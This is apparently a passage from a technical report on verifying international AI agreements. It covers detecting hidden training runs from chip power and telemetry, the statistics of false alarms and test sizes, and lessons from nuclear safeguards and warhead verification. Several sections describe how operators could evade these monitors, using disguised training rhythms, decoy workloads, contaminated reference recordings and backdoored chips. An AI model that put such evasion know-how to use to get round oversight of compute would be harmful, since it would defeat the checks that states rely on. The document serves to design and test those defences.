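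Test sets can hide this problem because they usually contain a far higher share of training than a verifier would see. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 97.39% of the windows that the classifier flagged were training, but the study's error rates imply that over half of all its test windows were training. If only one window in 1,000 were training, about 3% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

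### From flagged windows to a verdict on a site

The published false-alarm rates are per window, and a day contains many windows. Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06% per 30-second window of GPU telemetry would produce about 88 false alarms per GPU per day, or about 880,000 a day at a site with 10,000 GPUs, assuming the windows do not overlap and the GPUs do only permitted work. Kimpson and colleagues set their detector to flag 1% of five-minute windows of permitted work, which would produce about 2.9 false alarms a day at a site monitored through a single facility meter.

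A verifier can limit false alarms better by combining many windows than by raising the threshold for a single window. Getting only one false alarm a year from a meter would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% per five-minute window, and raising the threshold to reach that rate would miss more training. If false alarms are independent and affect 1% of windows, the chance of ten or more in a day's 288 windows is below 0.1%. A training run flagged in only 8% of windows would average 23 flags a day, so a rule that required ten would almost always catch it.

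That rule works only if the verifier fixes the observation time in advance. A verifier who kept watching and stopped whenever the count looked suspicious would raise more false alarms than planned. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this with a sequential test, which updates the evidence after every window:

1. It compares the window's score with 5,000 scores from separate windows of permitted work. If k of those scores are at least as high, the window's p-value is (1 + k) ÷ 5,001. A small p-value means that permitted work rarely scores so high.
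2. It converts the p-value into an evidence value, e = 1 ÷ (2√p).
3. It multiplies together the evidence values of all windows so far.
4. It raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

A window with a p-value of 0.25 has an evidence value of 1, which leaves the total unchanged. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5. A score above all 5,000 comparison scores multiplies it by about 35, so two such windows in a row would bring a new test's total to about 1,250 and raise an alarm within ten minutes.

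The test limits false alarms because the evidence value averages 1 when the work is permitted. The running product then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars is at most one in 1,000. Likewise, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% per run, no matter how long the verifier watches or when it stops.

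Kimpson and colleagues checked this on 2,000 simulated days of permitted work and got three false alarms, which is consistent with the limit. They also tested simulated training runs in which the operator varied the amount of work between weight updates to blur the rhythm. Against the most effective version of this disguise, the test flagged 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the remaining runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so longer observation would not have helped. A small model trained with this disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality.

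At a permanently monitored site, the verifier must also decide when to start the test. During permitted work, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window. After a quiet day, a new training run would need about 18 windows with the maximum evidence value to trigger an alarm, or an hour and a half instead of ten minutes. After a quiet month, it would need about 39 hours. The verifier could restart the test every day, but each restart adds a new 0.1% risk of a false alarm. Over a year, up to 31% of compliant sites could have at least one.

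The 0.1% limit also holds only if the site's permitted work resembles the 5,000 comparison windows and its false alarms are independent. A batch job with a training-like cycle could violate both conditions. If every window of the job had a p-value of 0.01, a new test would raise an alarm after five windows, or 25 minutes. Kimpson and colleagues recommend calibrating on the monitored site's own windows. Recording 5,000 of them would take about 17 days, but they would cover only the work the site ran during that time.

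### How many clean tests would be enough?

If a classifier's true error rate is p, its chance of making no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests without an error, testers commonly rule out any error rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3 ÷ n.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent cases of permitted work with no false alarms. To show a detection rate of at least 95%, the tester needs 59 training runs with no misses, because a classifier that detected only 95% would have a slightly less than 5% chance of catching all 59. One false alarm raises the first requirement to about 4,700 cases, and one miss raises the second to 93 runs.

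Such a strict test would also reject many good classifiers. One with a true detection rate of 99% would have a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59 runs. Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, on testing radiation detectors for false alarms therefore accounts for both the consumer's risk (accepting a bad detector) and the producer's risk (rejecting a good one). In a treaty, a state expecting inspection would worry most about accepting a classifier that raised too many false alarms, while its rival would worry most about accepting one that missed training. Before seeing any results, they would need to agree on the size of the test and how many errors to allow.

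A tester can also count time instead of cases. To show that a meter raises less than one false alarm a year, the tester would need about three meter-years of permitted work without an alarm. If the designers changed the classifier halfway through, the tester would have to start the count again.

### Why thousands of windows are not thousands of cases

Windows from one run share the same program, hardware and settings, so the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. In another of Kimpson and colleagues' simulated disguises, the detector flagged almost every window of runs with fewer than about 0.8 cycles a second, but only 8–20% of windows of runs above about 1.1 cycles a second. A tester who recorded one run for a day would have 288 windows but a sample of only one run, and would conclude that detection was almost perfect if the run was slow or poor if it was fast.

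Rahman and Tajdari's headline result has the same limitation. Their 26,496 windows come from 1,396 runs, or about 19 overlapping windows per run. They made 537 non-training runs in all. Even if none had caused a false alarm, these runs would have shown only that the false-alarm rate was below about 0.6% per run. They also came from fewer than 60 programs, so the bound for unfamiliar programs would be about 5%. One research team ran all of them, so they provide almost no evidence about unfamiliar operators.

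The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, makes a similar distinction between random and systematic error in its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but has no effect on systematic error. If a classifier mistakes an operator's main batch job for training, watching that job for another month won't correct the mistake.

The table compares the number of independent cases needed with what the public datasets contain.

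| Claim | Cases needed, with no errors | Closest public data |
|---|---|---|
| Detects at least 95% of frontier training runs | 59 runs | No recording of a current frontier run |
| Wrongly flags less than 0.1% of compliant sites per month | About 3,000 site-months | No power or traffic recording of a large serving site |
| Wrongly flags less than 5% of unfamiliar compliant operators | 59 operators | Request logs from about six serving operators, with no power or traffic readings |

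If laboratories released recordings of three frontier runs and a classifier detected all of them, this would show only that its detection rate was above 37%. Few organisations train frontier models, so 59 independent runs could take years to collect. Researchers could add smaller runs and simulations, but they would need a physical argument that a large run produces the same signal as a small one. That argument might be sound, as it is for the synchronised power swings of conventional pre-training, but the 59-run calculation cannot test it.

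### A warning from network security

Researchers have faced a similar problem for decades in network intrusion detection, where software looks for rare attacks in a great volume of ordinary traffic. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used machine learning for this task despite extensive academic research. One reason they gave was that errors do more harm here than in, for example, book recommendations. Every false alarm takes an analyst's time, so even a very low false-alarm rate can make a detector unusable. Ordinary traffic also varies greatly, and attackers adapt to the detector.

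Sommer and Paxson were especially critical of the field's public test data. Many researchers used recordings from a simulated US Air Force network, made in 1998 and 1999 for the defence research agency DARPA, or a dataset derived from them for the KDD Cup competition. By 2010, Sommer and Paxson considered both inadequate for any current study because the data were synthetic, a decade old, and so thoroughly studied that detecting the attacks in them no longer proved much.

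A public benchmark for training detectors could have the same problem. It would help researchers compare methods, but a high score would be weak evidence that a detector works at a site with newer chips and different customers. Sommer and Paxson advised keeping the task narrow and finding out why a detector succeeds or fails. For an AI agreement, a narrow task might be to decide whether one synchronised job is using more than 10,000 chips. A classifier for this task should be easier to test than one that has to name every job on a site.

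### Error targets in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards, which check that civilian nuclear material has not gone into weapons, already have explicit error targets. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group spent several years expressing the goal of safeguards in four numbers: the amount of material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. The group proposed values in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements. An AI agreement would need similar numbers, with the size of a training run in place of the amount of material.

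IAEA safeguards targets are less demanding than "treaty-grade" might suggest. The 2001 edition of the agency's glossary gives detection probabilities of 90% for "high" and 20% for "low", and a usual false-alarm probability of 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50% and gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm probability.

Inspectors use the detection targets to decide how many items to check. If a store has N items, and a cheat would have to tamper with at least D of them to obtain a significant amount of material, the sample size for a non-detection probability β is:

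n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Suppose a store has 300 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. The IAEA treats 8 kg as a significant quantity, which is four containers' worth, so D is 4. Inspectors would check 132 containers for a 90% chance of detection, or 17 for a 20% chance.

The same formula suggests that large training runs are easy to sample. If a site had 1,000 racks and a prohibited run used 200 of them, checking 12 racks at random would give a 90% chance of including at least one from the run. However, this assumes that the classifier never misses training on a rack that is checked. If the operator's disguise worked on one rack, it would probably work on the others.

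The safeguards false-alarm rates also apply to tests of whether material is missing over an accounting period, often about a year. A power detector that makes a decision every five minutes makes over 105,000 in a year. The IAEA estimates its measurement errors from historical data, often paired operator and inspector measurements from many inspections, but nobody has a comparable record for AI workloads.

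Meeting such targets does not guarantee that safeguards will catch a violation in time. Cochran argued that measurement uncertainty at a large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel could let a state divert a significant amount of plutonium undetected within about a month. A small percentage error in a very large fleet of chips could likewise hide a prohibited run. Cochran also thought the one-month detection goal for the most sensitive material left too little time for diplomacy.

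### Proof of a violation, or a reason to inspect?

The required accuracy depends mostly on what happens after an alarm. If a state would refuse inspectors, or could erase the evidence before they arrived, the classifier's output alone would have to justify an accusation. The table shows what this would require in the example with 1,000 sites, one violation a month and 95% detection.

| False-alarm rate per compliant site per month | False alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is genuine | Clean site-months needed to show the rate |
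|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 49% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 99% | About 300,000 |

To be 99% sure before making an accusation, states would need about 300,000 site-months of clean tests, or 25 years of monitoring all 1,000 sites. The hardware and workloads would change many times in that period.

If an alarm only leads to an inspection, the 1% rate in the first row may be good enough. Inspectors would make about ten unnecessary visits a month, and an average compliant site would receive one about every eight years. About 300 compliant site-months without a false alarm could support that rate. Supporting the safeguards' "high" detection target of 90% would require 29 runs without a miss. This is still more than the public data contain, but a dedicated testing programme could plausibly collect it.

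A second check then makes up for the classifier's limited accuracy. If the inspection also detected 95% of violations and wrongly accused 1% of compliant sites, positive results from both would make a violation about 90% likely. A single classifier would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01% to match that, and establishing its accuracy would take far more tests than either of the two methods needs. But the calculation works only if the two methods make independent mistakes. A second power meter would probably repeat the first one's error, while an inspector who examined the code might not.

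Safeguards work similarly. According to the 2001 glossary, a discrepancy in the records may have an innocent explanation, and only an unresolved one may lead the agency to determine that material is missing. If its information is inadequate, the agency can also carry out a special inspection after consulting the state.

These numbers support an approach like Baker and colleagues' plan, in which suspicious readings only prompt further questions. Monitoring more windows could not replace those questions, because it would make the verifier more certain that the rhythm resembles training but no more certain of what causes it.

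If alarms only lead to visits, an operator could exploit the system with decoys, meaning harmless work that imitates training. It could run them at many sites until the inspectors were overstretched or stopped taking alarms seriously, and then start the real run. Kimpson and colleagues did not test decoys because they thought an operator with something to hide would gain nothing by producing evidence of it, which is reasonable if each alarm leads to an accusation. To counter decoys, an agreement might need to require operators to declare in advance any permitted work with a training-like rhythm.

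## How could adequate reference data be collected between parties that distrust each other?

Every public trace comes from an operator that inspectors might one day visit, and outsiders can't check the trace's labels. If inspectors used these traces to decide what counts as suspicious, operators would have a reason to influence that decision. They could do so without falsifying anything, by publishing only the recordings that suited them.

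Conversely, the inspecting state could offer a classifier fitted to examples that make a rival's ordinary work look like training. Both sides would therefore want to check the examples before accepting a classification based on them.

Even a tamper-proof power meter can't confirm that the declared work really ran. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes such a meter and still needs a separate assumption that the work ran. Evidence of that has to come from another source, such as rerunning part of the declared job and comparing the results.

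### Four ways to collect better examples

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Confidentiality | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier runs known work on its own chips | Limited, because the operator's chips and software may differ | Low for a few chips, high for thousands | Reveals nothing about the operator | High against the operator, but the operator must trust the verifier's choice of examples |
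| Inspectors record declared work at the site | High for the work they record | Moderate, and repeated after major changes | Poor, because inspectors see code | Moderate, because the operator controls the machines |
| Both sides run calibration jobs at a shared facility | Moderate | High | Good if the jobs use open models | High, because both sides watch |
| Operators give production telemetry to a trusted body | Very high | Low to collect, higher to keep secure | Depends on the body | Low unless the body can check the labels |

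Gargiulo and Kulp made their recordings in the first way, and they knew every label because they launched every job. The weakness is that their chip differs from an operator's cluster. A verifier could narrow the gap in scale by running a training program on 10,000 chips for one day, without training a frontier model to completion. This would take 240,000 GPU-hours, or about $480,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The recording would show the synchronised cycle and, at the interruption rates operators report, three to six stops, but not how the signal changes over months.

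Recording at the site gives the verifier data from the right chips and software, but inspectors have to see code. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could live on site with limited contact with home until the secrets they had seen were out of date, which might take months or a couple of years. The operator could also replace sensitive prompts with harmless ones, since a model answering questions about sport should use power in much the same way as one answering questions about cybersecurity. It is harder to make sure that the chips are running the code the inspectors read.

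No published proposal seems to describe exactly this kind of shared calibration facility. The closest is the trusted cluster in the plan by Baker and colleagues, a small group of machines that both sides guard and use to re-run declared work. The same machines could run calibration jobs. Both sides would inspect the meters, agree on the program and watch it start. A small cluster couldn't show 10,000 chips working in sync, however, so the parties would need to borrow a large one for at least a few days.

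Production telemetry is the only likely source of recordings that cover months of a frontier run. Operators won't simply post these recordings online; Lablup, for example, has not published its 55 days of them. A trusted body could instead hold the recordings, run a proposed classifier on them and publish only the error rates. Baker and colleagues describe a related arrangement borrowed from the IAEA, in which inspectors read the measuring devices' logs on site while the owner supervises. The owner may also open a random sample of the devices to look for unauthorised functions.

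The labels would still depend on what the operator reports, so the trusted body would need to re-run randomly chosen parts of each job to check them. Even an honest operator's results may not repeat exactly, because they can depend on the type of chip and random variation in the hardware. The body would have to control that variation or learn how much is normal.

The recordings may also be sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. A fast recording of a commercial model might therefore reveal what the operator most wants to protect.

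### Recording permitted work

Scher and Thiergart's alternative is to record permitted work and flag departures from it, which requires no library of examples of prohibited work. Inspectors see the operator's code while they make the recordings, then monitor the site without access to the code. They ask to see the code again only if the signals depart from the recordings or the operator introduces a new kind of work.

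This approach makes cheating harder because hidden training has to resemble a particular declared workload, whereas under an ordinary classifier it only has to look unlike training. Scher and Thiergart expect most chips to serve a fairly small number of popular models, which would limit the number of recordings needed. They leave open how finely to divide the workloads, since serving a model on 16 chips may not look like serving it on 128.

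Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier run the declared workloads on similar chips in a secured cluster and record the signals there, a variant Kimpson calls a hybrid. The operator then has no control over the recording, but the recordings are useful only if the operator's own machines produce similar signals, and the similar chips might contain a hidden backdoor. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might find a way to finish the declared work in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signal, which would leave chip time for undeclared work.

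### A test on one chip

Kimpson tested the check in November 2026 with 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings from one H200. Kimpson fitted the model only to the declared work, which was decode, prefill and idling. The recordings also included ordinary training and training disguised in five ways.

The model is an isolation forest, a set of 500 random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random values of their features until each window is alone. Unusual windows usually need only a few splits, so a window gets a high score if it takes few splits on average. Kimpson set the threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work. The monitor scored a five-second window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were above the threshold.

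On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, among periods of declared inference. The recording cut four episodes short. The monitor detected all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detections because the monitor flagged at most a fifth of the windows between episodes.

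This is good evidence that the check can work, but the 188 episodes came from seven runs of one small model on one chip. If each run were counted as one independent case, the results would show only that the detection rate per run was above about 65%.

The false-alarm result is weaker. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during idling. Only 28.5 minutes were decode, and none were prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but over so short a time that is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour. Even one alarm every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large site, because separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 alarms an hour.

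An alarm also doesn't mean that the chip was training. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, which is correct for this kind of check. It flagged a run that calculated weight updates and threw them all away. Inspectors would still have to find out what the undeclared work was.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

The weak point of the method is the reference, Kimpson's term for the recordings of declared work. Inspectors might record decode but forget that the operator also declared idle time. In Kimpson's version of this mistake, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the inspectors would soon notice and could add the missing recording.

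Contamination of the reference data is more dangerous. If the operator manages to train a model while the inspectors are recording, the monitor may classify training as normal. It would then miss later training and raise no extra alarms on declared work, so its output would look the same as at a compliant site.

One safeguard is a control run, in which the verifier runs known training work and checks that the monitor raises an alarm. This exposed one faulty reference, caused by an incomplete recording. The monitor that used it flagged 0.17% of windows of ordinary training, while the working monitor flagged 100%. But a control run only shows that the monitor can detect work like the control. In a test of contamination, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed training that ran alongside inference.

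Kimpson therefore recommends control runs that resemble declared work as closely as hidden training might. The verifier would still need some examples of prohibited work, but only to test the monitor. Kimpson also advises inspectors to witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In a small exploratory test, a monitor using references from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of those from the rest of the same session.

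### Calibration in nuclear-test monitoring

Seismologists who monitor nuclear tests have had to build reference data in similar political conditions. They calculate an event's location from the times at which its waves reach different stations, but wave speed varies with the rock the waves pass through. Suppose a wave takes 127.6 seconds to reach a station 1,000 km away. An analyst who assumed a speed of 8 km a second would put the event about 1,020 km away, an error of about 20 km. Analysts can measure this error by recording a chemical explosion at a known place and time, then correct for it when they locate other events in the area. In 1999, experts preparing the monitoring system for the test-ban treaty drew up plans for a global calibration programme.

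Reference events are also graded by how precisely their location is known. In the International Seismological Centre's *Preliminary Ground Truth (GT) reference events (Proposed)*, a GT5 event's location is known to within 5 km with 95% confidence, and a GT1 event's to within 1 km. Much of the evidence for the best grades comes from outside the seismic network, such as overhead images of an explosion site or instruments inside a mine. According to *Reviewing Ground Truth Event Selection* (Gallacher, 2025), the events help national data centres locate possible tests more accurately.

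The Centre revises the list as standards change. A revision proposed in 2025 added about 75,000 events and removed 3,724 that no longer met the criteria, but the old list remains available. AI verifiers could copy both the grading and the record-keeping. However, most GT5 events are earthquakes, which nobody staged, while the party running an AI workload may have an interest in how it looks.

### Templates and attributes in warhead verification

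Inspectors confirming that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead can't look at the design, which is secret. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, compare two solutions. A template system compares the item's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead. An attribute system checks the item against agreed properties. One Russian-built attribute system, demonstrated in 2009, tested whether the item contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether its isotope ratio was below an agreed value.

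Kimpson's check is a template system. An attribute test for AI might check whether more than 10,000 chips are repeating the same cycle. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat and better suited to many items of the same type, while attributes suit varied items with common features. By analogy, templates should work best at a site that serves a few models all year, and attributes at a research cluster where the work changes every week. Attribute systems also don't have to store a secret reference, and the parties can test the equipment openly on an unclassified object, which for AI could be an open model.

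The hardest part of a template system is proving that the reference warhead is real. Inspectors could choose one at random from missiles already deployed, since a state is unlikely to have armed its missiles with fakes. Data centre inspectors could likewise select working servers at random and record them without notice. This would protect less well against faked reference data, because an operator can change a chip's program in seconds.

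A template can be very small. The Pantex plant in the US has used a template system since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium warhead cores in containers. Its successor needs only 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). Kimpson's check uses 25 numbers per window. A device could therefore keep only such summaries and display a yes or no, as warhead systems do behind what specialists call an information barrier. The inspected state would have to trust that the device leaked nothing, and the inspectors would have to trust that it had no hidden way to approve a fake.

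The parties also have to decide how close a match must be. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, says this takes a large population of both matching and non-matching items. Kimpson's results show why a large population is needed. The threshold of 0.629 was set by a few recordings, and resampling them moved it between 0.545 and 0.641. The lowest-scoring window of the best-hidden training run scored 0.658.

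### A specification for a useful dataset

The following specification is based on these lessons and on the gaps in the public data. The number of runs and sites would depend on the error rates the parties negotiated.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Workloads | Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, chat and agent serving, offline inference, development, scientific computing and idling, including start-up, checkpoints, failures and mixed use |
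| Scale | The same programs on 8, 64, 512, 4,096 and at least 10,000 chips where they can use them |
| Signals | Chip current, rack and site power, network traffic, chip telemetry and the job log, with clocks that agree to within a millisecond |
| Sampling rates | Chip current 50,000 times a second on a random sample of chips; rack and site power 20 times a second; telemetry 10 times a second; bytes sent and received every millisecond on a random sample of links |
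| Label evidence | A grade for every label, and separate labels for the window, the run and the facility |
| Held-out sites | Whole sites, operators and chip types that the classifier's designers never see |
| Updates | Every six months, and after any major change in chips, serving software or model design |

The parties could run the same program at several sizes to test whether the signal grows as expected, for instance whether the power swings of synchronised training grow in proportion to the number of chips. They should make each recording last at least a day and repeat it on other days.

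The shared clock lets a verifier check one signal against another. During a one-second training cycle, power should fall as network traffic rises, but clocks half a second apart would hide this pattern. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that an attacker would have to falsify every independent source to escape detection.

Electrical current can be measured much less often than the 10 million times a second that Gargiulo and Kulp used, because they found most of the useful signal below about 20,000 cycles a second. The equipment needs a filter to remove faster fluctuations. Kimpson used no such filter, and in the idle recordings, faster fluctuations that appeared as false slow ones may have outweighed the real signal by a factor of up to 13. At two bytes per reading, 50,000 readings a second produce 8.6 GB per chip per day. Recording all 10,000 chips would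 produce 86 TB a day, and recording a random sample of 100 would produce under 1 TB.

The label grades could follow the seismic example:

- **Grade 0:** both sides watched the job start, and a trusted cluster reproduced randomly chosen parts of it.
- **Grade 1:** one side's inspectors watched the job start and checked the code.
- **Grade 2:** only the operator described the job, but independent records agree with the description.
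- **Grade 3:** only the operator described the job.

Alibaba's job types would be grade 3. Unlike the seismic grades, these grades only rank kinds of evidence and don't include a probability of error. The trusted body could estimate that probability for each grade by investigating a random sample of the labels in it.

The trusted body should keep the held-out recordings sealed and limit how often designers can submit a classifier. Otherwise, designers could keep adjusting the classifier until it fit the sealed data.

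Even six months between updates may be too long, given how quickly separate prefill and decode spread through Alibaba's fleet. Old recordings should stay available under their original version number so both sides can rerun the test that a classifier passed when they agreed to use it.
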